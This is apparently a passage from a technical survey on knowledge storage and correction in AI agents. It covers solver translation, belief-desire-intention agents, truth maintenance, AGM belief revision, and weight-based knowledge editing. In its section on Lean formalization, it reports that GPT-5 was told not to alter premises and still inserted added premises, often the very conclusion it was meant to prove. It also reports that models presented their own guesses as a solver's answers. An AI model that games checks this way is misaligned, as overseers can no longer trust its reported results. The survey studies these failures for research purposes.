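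Sometimes the main problem is applying an entry, not retrieving it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) examined 722 cases in which an agent using Mem0 could state a user's preference when asked, but ignored it when giving advice. Such an agent may report a user's pollen allergy when asked and still recommend a spring picnic in a field. When users had stated their preferences explicitly, failed retrieval caused nearly half of the errors. In other cases the model received the preference directly and still did not apply it. Showing that a model relied on an entry requires separate tests, since it could answer correctly without using it.

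### Translating entries for a solver

Another design uses the language model only as a translator. The model turns the entries and the question into formulas, and a solver such as Z3, a widely used automated reasoning program, draws the conclusion. The solver's inference is sound, but *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) points out that this design moves the risk of error into the translation. For example, the note "only doors with badge readers lock in the evening" means that any door that locks in the evening has a reader. If the model translates it as "every door with a reader locks in the evening", the solver will correctly derive from the translation that A is locked, even though the note doesn't support that conclusion.

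A translation can fail to run, or it can run and mean the wrong thing. How often it fails to run varies widely between models. On one set of logic puzzles, *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) counted 1,257 execution errors for one language model and only three errors of any kind for another. These failures are visible, whereas errors of meaning are harder to notice and eliminate. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), reports that models write well-formed planning problems 96.1% of the time on one benchmark, but found no study with fewer than 10% errors of meaning on open-ended tasks. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives an example of how small these errors can be: a model writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, and a solver treats the two as unrelated.

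Clark and Katz check a language model's translations of English into logic with a hand-built English grammar rather than another language model. The grammar produces the possible readings of a sentence, and Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. A sentence may have several readings, since "a guard checks every door" can mean that one guard checks them all or that different guards check different doors. The program abstains if it cannot finish the search or does not support the sentence's construction. A language model trying to repair faulty translations succeeded 4.8% of the time without this check, 22.8% with its feedback, and 62.6% when also shown the closest permitted reading.

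With the check in place, the system abstained on some problems and answered the rest correctly. However, three of the four benchmarks are established tests with fairly simple sentences, and the check cannot supply assumptions that a sentence leaves out, which is a common problem in real documents.

#### Wrong translation and wrong inference

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of error in a test on clauses from real nondisclosure agreements. Five language models translated each clause and a statement about it into formulas. Each model then decided from its own formulas whether the clause implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither, and Z3 was run on the same formulas for comparison. Always answering "neither" would have scored 48%.

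| Language model | Accuracy, model as reasoner | Accuracy, Z3 as reasoner | Unusable translations after up to three repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

With DeepSeek's translations, Z3 failed to give the correct answer in 54.7% of cases. The program was unusable in 23.6% of cases, and in about 31% it ran but gave the wrong answer. Because Z3's inference is sound, these wrong answers must come from errors in the translation or in the benchmark's label. Some labels are disputable, since the two annotators agreed on only 81% of them.

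The language models scored higher than Z3, but not because they were better at logic. In 15.3% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model, they reported a definite answer as the solver's when running the formulas gave "neither". They rarely missed a conclusion that Z3 could derive (0.7% to 4.4%). Wang and colleagues think the models filled gaps in the formulas with their own assumptions. This often produced the right answer, but an answer that depends on an assumption outside the store may stay the same when somebody corrects the store.

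Proofs can hide the same problem. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. When the models translated and proved in one pass, a language model judge rated the translation faithful in 95 of 124 wrong answers. This is odd because a valid proof from faithful premises cannot reach a false conclusion. However, some of the benchmark's problems had contradictory premises, and the judge missed at least one mistranslation, in which "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores. The 95 cases are therefore poor evidence of wrong inference.

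Kim and colleagues then split the work into a translation stage and a proof stage, and told the models not to change the translated premises while proving. GPT-5 added premises anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they classified, the added premise was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but made its mistakes in the translation, where comparing the two stages cannot reveal them. Ordinary code can easily block GPT-5's additions by rejecting any proof whose premises have changed. An agent's reasoner needs a similar restriction if it can write to the knowledge base.

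### Belief-desire-intention agents

Belief-desire-intention designs keep three kinds of entry: beliefs about the world, desires the agent might pursue, and intentions, which are the desires it has committed itself to. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, describe a version from the University of Utah in which a language model does most of the work:

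1. It turns a question into beliefs and a desire.
2. It turns the desire into an intention with a test for success, such as "the belief final_answer is known".
3. It picks a plan from a library or writes a new one.
4. It carries out the steps with tools such as web search, and stores the results as beliefs.
5. The program checks each step, without relying on the model's own report that it succeeded.
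6. It checks whether the agent has fulfilled the intention, and returns to step 3 if not.
7. After every few intentions, the model reviews the library and keeps, refines or removes plans, which is a thinker's job.

About 90% of the checks in step 5 only look for a belief with the expected name, so they can't catch a wrong value. One question asked how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon at his record pace. The agent searched for the speed of light instead, and its answer was too small by several orders of magnitude. A belief called "denominator" passes the check whether it holds a running speed or the speed of light. The model can write a short Prolog program for harder checks, but it rarely did, and the programs often failed.

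With Qwen3-8B, a small language model, the agent answered 5 of 53 questions (9.4%) from the easiest level of the GAIA benchmark. Starting with 52 plans from earlier runs did not change the score, although it led the agent to the right method and a nearly correct answer on the Kipchoge question. Three rounds of attempts, with feedback on wrong answers, raised the total to 7. Lawton and colleagues blame unreliable web searches and poor choice of tools. They did not run the same model without the loop, so the results do not show whether the design helps or hurts. They have not yet built their planned versioned knowledge base with provenance, so the agent's factual beliefs do not persist between sessions.

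### Answering before the beliefs are up to date

An agent that talks to people can't always wait for slow reasoning. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) splits a sleep-coaching agent into a Talker, which replies at once, and a Reasoner, which plans and records beliefs about the user in structured fields for goals, habits and barriers. The Reasoner is therefore partly a learner. The Talker reads the latest beliefs from memory.

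The Talker's beliefs can be out of date. In one conversation, a user asked for a plan to deal with noise and light in the bedroom. The stored beliefs still placed the conversation in its opening phase, so the Talker improvised a generic plan without waiting, and the user had to ask for something more step-by-step. Christakopoulou and colleagues have the Talker wait whenever the stored phase is "planning", but the Reasoner has to update that phase first, so the Talker can fail to wait when it should. They report example conversations but no measurements, so it is unclear how often this happens or how much time the split saves.

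## Correcting an entry and what depends on it

A reasoner may draw many conclusions from one entry, so anyone who corrects the entry also has to deal with those conclusions. Entries added by learners regularly need such corrections. One Companion program, which learns by reading, extracted 976 common-sense facts from 2,679 Simple English Wikipedia articles. Nakos and Forbus report a precision of 71.4%, so about 280 of the facts were wrong. Deleting a wrong fact is easy, but entries already derived from it stay in the store and continue to affect the agent's behavior. Gao and colleagues' fifth rule for thinkers therefore requires a thinker to withdraw whatever depends on a retracted entry. Programs have been able to do this since the 1970s through a method called truth maintenance.

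### Storing the reasons for each conclusion

Jon Doyle published an influential truth maintenance system in 1979. It works alongside the reasoner. Each time the reasoner draws a conclusion, the system stores a justification, which is a list of the entries the conclusion rests on. It also marks every entry as "in" if the agent currently believes it and "out" if not. Suppose it is 18:45 and the robot has decided to go through door C:

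| Entry | Content | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doors with badge readers lock at 18:00 | The robot's sightings |
| 2 | Door A has a badge reader | The floor plan |
| 3 | It is 18:45 | The clock |
| 4 | Door A is locked (probability 0.95) | Entries 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Go through C | Entry 4, the entries on door C and the route times |

A justification is valid while every entry on its list is in. It can also list entries that must be out, which allows conclusions such as "C is open unless someone has reported it blocked". A report that C is blocked then takes this conclusion out, even though nobody has retracted anything.

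If someone retracts entry 1, and no justification involves entries that have to be out, the procedure is as follows:

1. The system marks entry 1 as out.
2. It follows the links forward and provisionally marks as out every conclusion that used entry 1, directly or through another conclusion. Here these are entries 4 and 5.
3. It looks for another justification for each of them, and puts a conclusion back in if all the entries on that list are in.
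4. It repeats step 3 until nothing changes. Whatever is still out stays in the store with its justifications, in case entry 1 returns.

Suppose a guard reported at 18:40 that he had locked A by hand. Entry 4 then has a second justification, so it comes back in, and so does entry 5, which depends on it. Without the guard's report, both stay out and the reasoner has to make a new plan.

The system marks all the dependent entries as out before it looks for other support, because conclusions can support each other in a circle. For example, the robot might have inferred from door A being locked that the corridor behind it is closed, and might also have a rule that doors to closed corridors are locked. If the system checked these two entries one at a time, each would keep the other in after the original reason was gone.

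Marking "A is locked" as out does not mark "A is open" as in, so the robot needs another entry to determine whether A is open.

### Storing the assumptions behind each conclusion

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time. To find out what would follow if the locks engaged at 20:00, the robot would have to retract the old rule, let the change spread, and later undo it all. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, avoids this by labelling each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. For the robot, the assumptions might be:

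- E: the locks engage at 18:00
- L: the locks engage at 20:00
- R: door A has a badge reader
- G: the guard's report is right

The conclusion "A is locked at 18:45" then has the label {E, R}, {G}, because either set is enough to support it. "A is open at 18:45" has the label {L, R}. A conclusion holds if the agent's current assumptions include at least one of the sets in its label. If the agent assumes E and R, A is locked. If the agent replaces E with L, A is open, and the program doesn't have to withdraw anything.

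The program builds a conclusion's label from the labels of the entries that the conclusion uses. For example, "The robot cannot get through A" depends on A being locked and on the robot having no badge (N), so its label is {E, R, N}, {G, N}. The program drops any set that contains a smaller set from the same label, because the conclusion follows without the extra assumptions.

If the agent assumes L, R and G together, it follows that A is both locked and open. The program records {L, R, G} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, and removes any set containing it from every label. Conclusions that do not depend on this combination remain usable, so the whole store does not have to be consistent. However, labels can grow very long. With 20 assumptions, a single conclusion could in the worst case need 184,756 sets. De Kleer recommends the method for problems where a program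 must explore many alternatives, so Doyle's version is probably enough for a robot that gets an occasional correction.

De Kleer's idea came partly from a program for finding faults in electronic circuits. The program assumes that every component works, predicts the measurements, and looks at the assumptions behind any prediction that fails. The robot could look for a bad entry in the same way. If it expects A to be open and finds it locked, the mistake must be among the entries that led to the prediction.

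### The manager's correction

On 1 March the building manager tells the robot that from that day the locks engage at 20:00. The learner stores the new rule with its starting date and the manager as its source, and closes the old rule at the end of February. At 18:45, truth maintenance and the reasoner update the rest:

| Entry | After the correction |
|---|---|
| Doors with badge readers lock at 18:00 | Still in the store, but only for dates before 1 March |
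| A was locked at 18:30 on a February evening | Unchanged |
| A is locked at 18:45 today | Withdrawn |
| A will be locked at 20:30 today | Stays, now justified by the new rule |
| The route through A takes 2 minutes | Unchanged |
| Go through C | Withdrawn; the robot plans again |

If the new rule is as reliable as the old one was, the probability that A is open at 18:45 is 0.95. The route through A now takes 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 7 = 2.25 minutes on average, and the route through C still takes 5.5, so the robot goes through A. The manager corrected one sentence and didn't need to know which plans relied on it.

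Some jobs need corrections to take effect quickly. In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) analyse what a system would need to help air traffic controllers, whose rules can change from one day to the next. If the minimum distance between aircraft changes, a controller should ideally be able to tell the system, which should adapt almost at once.

### What happens without the date

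Suppose the learner stores the manager's message as "doors with badge readers lock at 20:00" and leaves out the date. The new rule then also covers February, when the robot found those doors locked at 18:30. If six of its twelve visits to A and B were at 18:30, each of those six sightings has probability 0.95 under the old rule and 0.05 under the new one. Together they favour the old rule by 19⁶ to 1, or about 47 million to 1. A thinker that scores rules against all the stored sightings will reject the manager's rule, and the robot will go back to door C.

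Once the correction includes a date, the February visits no longer count against it. But the pattern "18:00 until the end of February, then 20:00" is longer than "always 18:00". If the change takes 12 extra bits, the odds for the dated pattern start at 1 to 4,096. Finding A open at 18:45 on three March visits would multiply those odds by 6,859, making the dated pattern slightly more likely. But the manager controls the locks and should not have to wait three evenings for the robot to accept his correction, so the thinker should also treat his message as strong evidence.

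A stricter rule that forbids thinkers to overrule a person at all would have protected the undated rule, but it would also protect people's mistakes. If the manager meant 1 April, the robot would find A locked at 18:45 every evening and keep trying it. Bieger and Thórisson want knowledge to remain defeasible, meaning that new evidence can always overturn it. A sensible compromise is to let a thinker flag a conflict with the manager's entry but not delete the entry. After two failed visits, the robot would ask the manager about the date and plan with the recent sightings until he replied. The robot also has to check who is speaking, because a false entry from anyone who can pass for the manager would get the same protection.

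### Belief revision

AGM is the dominant theory of how to change beliefs rationally. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes its three operations. K is a set of beliefs, p is a sentence, and Cn(K) is everything that follows logically from K.

- Expansion adds p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
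- Contraction, K − p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision combines the other two operations. The agent first gives up the belief that p is false and then adds p, so K ∗ p = (K − ¬p) + p. This formula is known as the Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi. AGM does not prescribe a procedure for these operations, but gives postulates that any rational procedure should satisfy. The basic postulates for revision are:

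| Postulate | Formal statement | What it requires of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | It believes the correction |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | It does not end up with contradictory beliefs |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | It gains nothing beyond the correction and what follows from that and its old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | It gives up nothing if the correction conflicts with nothing |
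| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | It believes everything that follows from its beliefs |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of a correction makes no difference |

Two more postulates cover corrections with several parts. Roughly, if the robot accepts one part and the next does not conflict with its updated beliefs, accepting the next part too should leave it with the same beliefs as receiving both at once.

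No real agent can satisfy closure, so later versions of the theory use a belief base, a finite set of sentences that does not include all its consequences. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) explains that revision is still computationally intractable in the worst case, so large systems often have to approximate it.

#### Which belief to give up

Suppose that at 18:45 one day in February the robot pushes door A and it opens. The robot had inferred that A was locked from three entries: the rule about badge readers, the entry that A has a reader, and the clock reading. Dropping any one of them removes the contradiction, and logic alone doesn't determine which one to drop.

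AGM contraction considers every way of removing as little as possible, picks the best ones, and keeps only what they have in common. Here there are three options, each dropping one entry. If the robot judges that dropping the rule and dropping the reader tie for best, it drops both and keeps only the clock reading, although dropping either one would have been enough.

To choose which beliefs to give up, the robot needs a ranking of them, which Gärdenfors called epistemic entrenchment. It gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. The ranking has to obey some logical rules. For example, "A and B are both locked" cannot be more entrenched than "A is locked", because a robot that gives up the second belief has to give up the first too. The ranking must also cover every pair of beliefs, even unrelated ones such as the length of a route and the name of a guard.

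These rules leave most of the ranking open. Gärdenfors suggested keeping the beliefs with the most explanatory power, so an agent would normally keep a law of nature and give up a single factual statement. This is poor advice for the robot, whose rule is clearly the one to doubt because it generalizes from two doors, while the entry about the reader comes from a floor plan. Almeida and Casals note that the theory needs such preferences but offers little guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts.

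An entry's provenance and status can help here, but designers still have to decide how much the manager's word counts against six sightings.

The way an agent stores its beliefs also affects how it responds to a correction. Suppose two robots both believe that door A has a reader and that it locks in the evening. The first stored these beliefs as two separate observations, while the second inferred that the door locks because it has a reader and a rule says that doors with readers lock in the evening. An observer at Newell's knowledge level could not distinguish the robots by their answers about door A, which are the same. But if staff say that the door has no reader after all, the first robot still believes that it locks and the second does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such belief bases as statically but not dynamically equivalent.

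#### Corrections that an agent may refuse

Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision, because it requires the agent to accept every input, including the joke sign on door C. Philosophers have proposed several alternatives. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent has a protected set of core beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts them. In selective revision, the agent may accept only part of an input.

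Selective revision is one way to handle the missing date. The undated rule "doors with badge readers lock at 20:00" implies the weaker "from 1 March, doors with badge readers lock at 20:00". The robot could accept only the weaker rule and keep the old one for February, when its own sightings support it. But the manager might have meant that the old rule was never right, so the robot should ask him when it can.

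#### The dispute over recovery

The most debated postulate is recovery, K ⊆ (K − p) + p, which applies to contraction. It requires an agent that gives up a belief and later accepts it again to regain every belief it lost. This seems right for a person who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then believes it again.

The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells him that the book is a novel, so he stops believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. He should now believe that she had a child. Recovery also requires him to believe again in the son and the daughter, which he has no reason to do.

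This happens because a logically closed set contains many sentences that nobody would write down. If it contains "Cleopatra had a son", it also contains "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", because the first sentence implies the second. A contraction that removes as little as possible keeps the second sentence, which alone does not imply that she had a child. When the reader then accepts that she had a child, it follows again that she had a son.

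Recovery remains in use partly because it prevents needless losses and is hard to replace. Severe withdrawal, one proposed alternative, avoids recovery but links unrelated beliefs. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up at least one of these beliefs would make her lose the other too. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet found a plausible contraction for logically closed sets that avoids recovery.

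The problem is easier for an agent that stores its reasons. When the book turns out to be a novel, truth maintenance withdraws the claims that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, along with the conclusion that she had a child. The reliable source then supports only the conclusion that she had a child. If the friend was wrong and the book is a history, the agent restores the book's entry and the claims about both children.

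### Whether people can find the right entry

Truth maintenance only helps once somebody has identified the entry that is wrong. In the 1970s Randall Davis at Stanford built TEIRESIAS, a program that helped medical experts do this for MYCIN's rules:

1. The expert tells the program that MYCIN has reached a wrong conclusion.
2. TEIRESIAS shows the rules behind the conclusion, and the expert works back through them until he finds one that is wrong or sees that one is missing.
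3. The expert writes the change in a restricted form of English, and TEIRESIAS shows him its own version of the rule so that he can check it.
4. The program compares the rule with similar ones. If they usually mention some factor that the new rule leaves out, it suggests adding that factor.
5. It runs the case again to see whether the conclusion is now right.

Davis demonstrated the program in sample sessions, which are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The sessions show that an expert can trace a bad conclusion to the rule that produced it, but not how often experts choose the right rule. Rerunning the same case also does not show whether the repair has made the answer to another case wrong.

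In 2015, Todd Kulesza, Margaret Burnett and colleagues published a controlled experiment on what they called explanatory debugging. Their 77 participants had to improve a program that sorted messages by topic, either hockey or baseball. One group used a version that explained which words had led to each prediction and let them add or remove words or change how much a word counted. The other group didn't have these explanations and could correct the program only by labelling messages. The group with explanations scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood the program, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

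This is good evidence that ordinary people can use a readable model to correct a program. But the group with explanations also had more ways to make changes, so the result does not show how much the explanations contributed. The classifier was also simple. Changing the weight of "goalie" affects every message that contains the word, but unlike MYCIN's experts, the participants did not have to trace an error through a chain of stored conclusions.

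### Whether language-model agents drop outdated conclusions

Most language-model agents store notes without justifications, so the model itself has to work out which notes a new fact affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tests how well models do this. In one example, a user says he cycles to work every day and months later mentions that he has broken his leg. He never says he has stopped cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan his commute by bike. None of the seven earlier benchmarks that the paper compares covers cases where a change in one fact makes a related memory invalid.

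The benchmark has 400 scenarios, each in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario comes with three questions:

- One asks directly about the old belief, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- Another takes the old belief for granted, as in a request for a maintenance plan for the bike he rides every day.
- A third mentions neither statement but depends on the new one, as in a request for this week's commuting plan.

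The best model answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often found the new information but failed to act on it, and they often accepted outdated assumptions in the questions. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer ones may do better. Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland finds a bark scorpion in his boot during relentless dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that he has moved away, although he could be on holiday.

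Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, shows that a language model handles changed requests much better when it only classifies each request as an addition, a retraction or a revision, and ordinary code works out which steps are affected. For example, an agent has filtered hotels by location and then by rating, and the user now asks for something near the airport. The results of both filters are out of date, because the rating filter was applied to hotels in the old location. A language model that judges each step separately wrongly keeps the rating results, because the user's wishes about ratings have not changed. On a simple benchmark, this method achieved less than half of the available savings from reusing earlier work. When code worked out the affected steps, every model tested matched the best possible result.

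The ordinary code can only do this if it has a record of which steps depend on which. In a hotel search, the order of the steps provides this information, but a collection of notes may contain no links. *PACMI* (2026), a method for withdrawing an agent's outdated memories, uses links labelled by people and leaves inferring them from the text to future research. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) presents Tether, a system that recovers missing links. An outdated conclusion would stay in place if Tether missed a link, and a false link could cause a good conclusion to be removed. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) includes a check, like step 3 of Doyle's procedure, to avoid removing a conclusion that another good reason still supports.

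*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) analyses a rule under which an agent accepts an update only after validating everything the update depends on. This prevents damage from bad premises, but it can also hold back useful updates. If the robot didn't rely on the manager's message until someone confirmed it, it would take the slow route through C every evening until then.

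## Correcting knowledge held in a network's weights

Truth maintenance follows links between entries, which a trained network lacks. Suppose the delivery robot relies on a language model that learned from old building manuals that door A locks at 18:00. Someone has since reset that one lock to 20:00. To correct the model, an engineer can retrain it on updated text, change some of its weights directly, or supply the new fact each time it answers. Knowledge editing, also called model editing, changes a stored fact without retraining, by altering weights or adding small components.

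### Finding and overwriting a fact

Language models are usually transformers, networks made of many layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, a smaller network that processes each word separately. Kevin Meng and colleagues, who published the editing method ROME in 2022, used causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "the Eiffel Tower", until the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the model's internal state at one place at a time and recorded which restorations brought the answer back. Restoring the output of a few MLPs in the middle layers had a disproportionate effect.

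Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, explain how ROME uses this finding. It treats an MLP as a memory. The first half of the MLP turns the subject into a list of numbers called a key, k. The second half, a matrix W, turns the key into a value that carries the fact. To make the key retrieve a new value v, ROME in its simplest form computes

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

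Here v − Wk is the difference between the value we want and the one the model retrieves now. In a toy version, each key has two numbers and the value is the hour at which a door locks. Suppose W is (18, 6), door A's key is (1, 0) and door B's key is (0.8, 0.6). W then gives 18 for both doors, since 0.8 × 18 + 0.6 × 6 = 18. To change A's value to 20, ROME adds (2, 0), and W becomes (20, 6). W now gives 20 for door A, but 0.8 × 20 + 0.6 × 6 = 19.6 for door B. Door B still locks at 18, but its retrieved value changed because its key overlaps with A's.

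MEMIT (Meng et al., 2023) handles many key-value pairs together and spreads the change over several layers, so it can insert thousands of facts in one pass. Neither method guarantees that other facts stay unchanged.

In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang and colleagues add a guarantee that an edit will not change a chosen sample of facts. Their program finds the null space, the set of directions that do not overlap with any of the sample's keys, and changes the weights only along those directions. In the toy version, the only direction that does not overlap with B's key is (0.6, −0.8). The program adds 3.33 times this direction to W, which becomes (20, 3.33). A then gives 20, and B still gives 18.

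This protects only what is in the sample. Suppose the front gate opens at 6:00 and has the key (0, 1). If the gate is not in the sample, the edit changes its answer to 3.33, whereas ROME would have left it at 6. If the sample includes both B and the gate, no direction is left in which to change A. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so there is far more room for edits, but it is still finite.

### What a good edit has to do

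Researchers score edits on four properties, which go by various names.

| Measure | What it asks | After the edit "door A locks at 20:00" |
|---|---|---|
| Success (reliability, efficacy) | Does the model give the new answer to the prompt used for the edit? | "When does door A lock?" gives 20:00 |
| Generality | Does it also do so when the wording changes? | "From what time is door A shut?" gives 20:00 |
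| Locality (specificity) | Do unrelated answers stay the same? | Door B still locks at 18:00 |
| Portability | Do answers that follow from the new fact change? | The robot can go through A at 18:45 |

Portability and locality together come close to measuring correctability. Success and generality are easier to achieve, since a model could score well on both by producing "20:00" whenever door A is mentioned. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) suggests that this happens. It tests edited models on both ordinary prompts and negated ones, roughly "door A does not lock at". On one standard set of facts, models edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 96.4% of ordinary prompts and 93.0% of negated ones, though the second figure should have been low.

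Locality also declines. Suresh and Hariharan used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The edited model preferred the new answer to the old one in 99% of cases, and in 93% when the wording changed. But its score on closely related facts that should not have changed fell from 89% to 69%.

### Consequences that do not follow

Cohen and colleagues were among the first to test portability systematically, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). If an edit gives a man a new son, the model should also treat the man's other children as the son's siblings. Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often failed to make such changes consistently, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. *MQuAKE* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests models on questions that require linking several facts. For example,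 after an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the model has to name the prime minister's spouse. Edited models recalled the new facts well but did very badly on these questions.

The editing formulas do not represent what follows from a fact. In the toy example, editing A moved B by 1.6 hours, which was a mistake because only A's lock had changed. If the manager had reset every door with a badge reader, B should have moved by the full 2 hours. The overlap between the two keys is the same in both cases, so the program cannot use it to distinguish them.

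Some of the most prominent later evaluations leave out portability. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) exclude it from *The Mirage of Model Editing* because they regard it as a question of reasoning, and their group's follow-up does not include it in its main tests. The follow-up reports much higher success scores, but these are not evidence that edited models now draw the consequences of a corrected fact.

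### How the tests inflated the scores

The *Mirage* study tests whether editing can correct a model's real errors. Yang and colleagues collected 19,249 questions from three common question-answering datasets and applied six editing methods, making each edit to a fresh copy of the model. After editing, Llama 2 7B correctly answered an average of 38.5% of the questions it had originally failed, whereas earlier work had reported about 96%.

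Most of the difference came from how researchers had tested the models. The usual test uses teacher forcing, in which the program feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks whether it predicts the next word each time. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets the first name wrong, it still receives "Wilhelm" before predicting "Conrad". The test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer and gives credit for partial matches. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions, removing these aids in stages. The table includes GRACE, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and stores corrections in an added component.

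| Test conditions, each added to those above | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Task instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% |
| A language model judges whether the answer is right | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% |

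The last step is the most debatable. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going, for instance by repeating Röntgen's name. The full output is the fairer test because users do not know the correct answer's length and cannot cut the output off there, though a forgiving reader might accept some of these answers.

Results were much worse when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model one after another. Average success across the six methods and three models was about 9%, and the best method, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%. New edits disrupted earlier ones. GRACE left all unrelated answers unchanged but got only about 2% of the corrected questions right.

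### Fine-tuning as a reply

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers raise these scores by changing the order of training, which they blame for much of the failure of fine-tuning. Earlier implementations trained on one fact until the model had memorized it, then moved on to the next and never returned. Ordinary training goes through all the facts many times. Switching to the ordinary order, with no other change, raised the success rate of one method on Llama 3 8B from 75.3% to 99.7% for 1,000 facts.

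Yang and colleagues also tested 160 places to make the change in that model. Training almost any of them gave near-perfect success, so an engineer can overwrite a fact somewhere other than where the model recalls it. The choice of place had more effect on general ability and on answers to reworded questions. Their final method, LocFT-BF, trains one small part of the network, usually in a later layer. The following results are for 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B under the stricter scoring of the *Mirage* study.

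| Method | Success | Generality | General ability (57.3% before editing) | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% | 12.3 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 22.7% | 55.9% | 0.2 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% | 0.3 |

LocFT-BF made 100,000 edits to a model of 72 billion parameters with a success rate of 99.8%, and the model's general ability score fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. This is strong evidence against the claim that weight editing cannot scale. But the model gave the new answer to only 57.6% of reworded questions. On a harder dataset, which puts irrelevant text before the question, this rate was between 12% and 40% after 3,000 edits, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues report that more varied training examples improve it considerably.

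The method also needs all the edits at once. If corrections arrive one at a time, an engineer must either wait for a batch or add each new fact to the full list and train again. At 0.27 seconds per edit, retraining on 3,000 facts takes about 14 minutes. Somebody therefore has to keep the list of corrected facts outside the network, and that list is itself a small knowledge base.

### Where long runs of edits break down

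AlphaEdit's designers had tested up to 3,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000. After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer to the alternative in only 48% to 49% of cases, where random guessing would score 50%. At 10,000 edits, one model had recovered to 98% and another to 69%. Suresh and Hariharan cannot explain these recoveries, which may come from a fault in the evaluation.

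Other abilities also declined. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. An engineer updating facts could therefore weaken a safeguard without noticing. The edited models' free text was also often incoherent, although a bug in the published code may be partly responsible.

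AlphaEdit worked well on some newer models, but after 2,000 edits its success was below 50% on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. It may fail on Gemma 2 because that model rescales an MLP's output before passing it on, which AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for. Performance can also drop after far fewer edits when they concern the same subject. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method for such edits, but the method's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

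### Removing a fact altogether

Unlearning methods are meant to delete knowledge without replacing it, for example because someone has asked for their data to be removed. A common benchmark, TOFU, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. A model first learns about all of them, and the unlearning method must then make it forget a few. Ideally, the result is indistinguishable from a model that never learned about those authors. NPO, a strong training-based method, can meet this standard, but the model gets worse at other questions.

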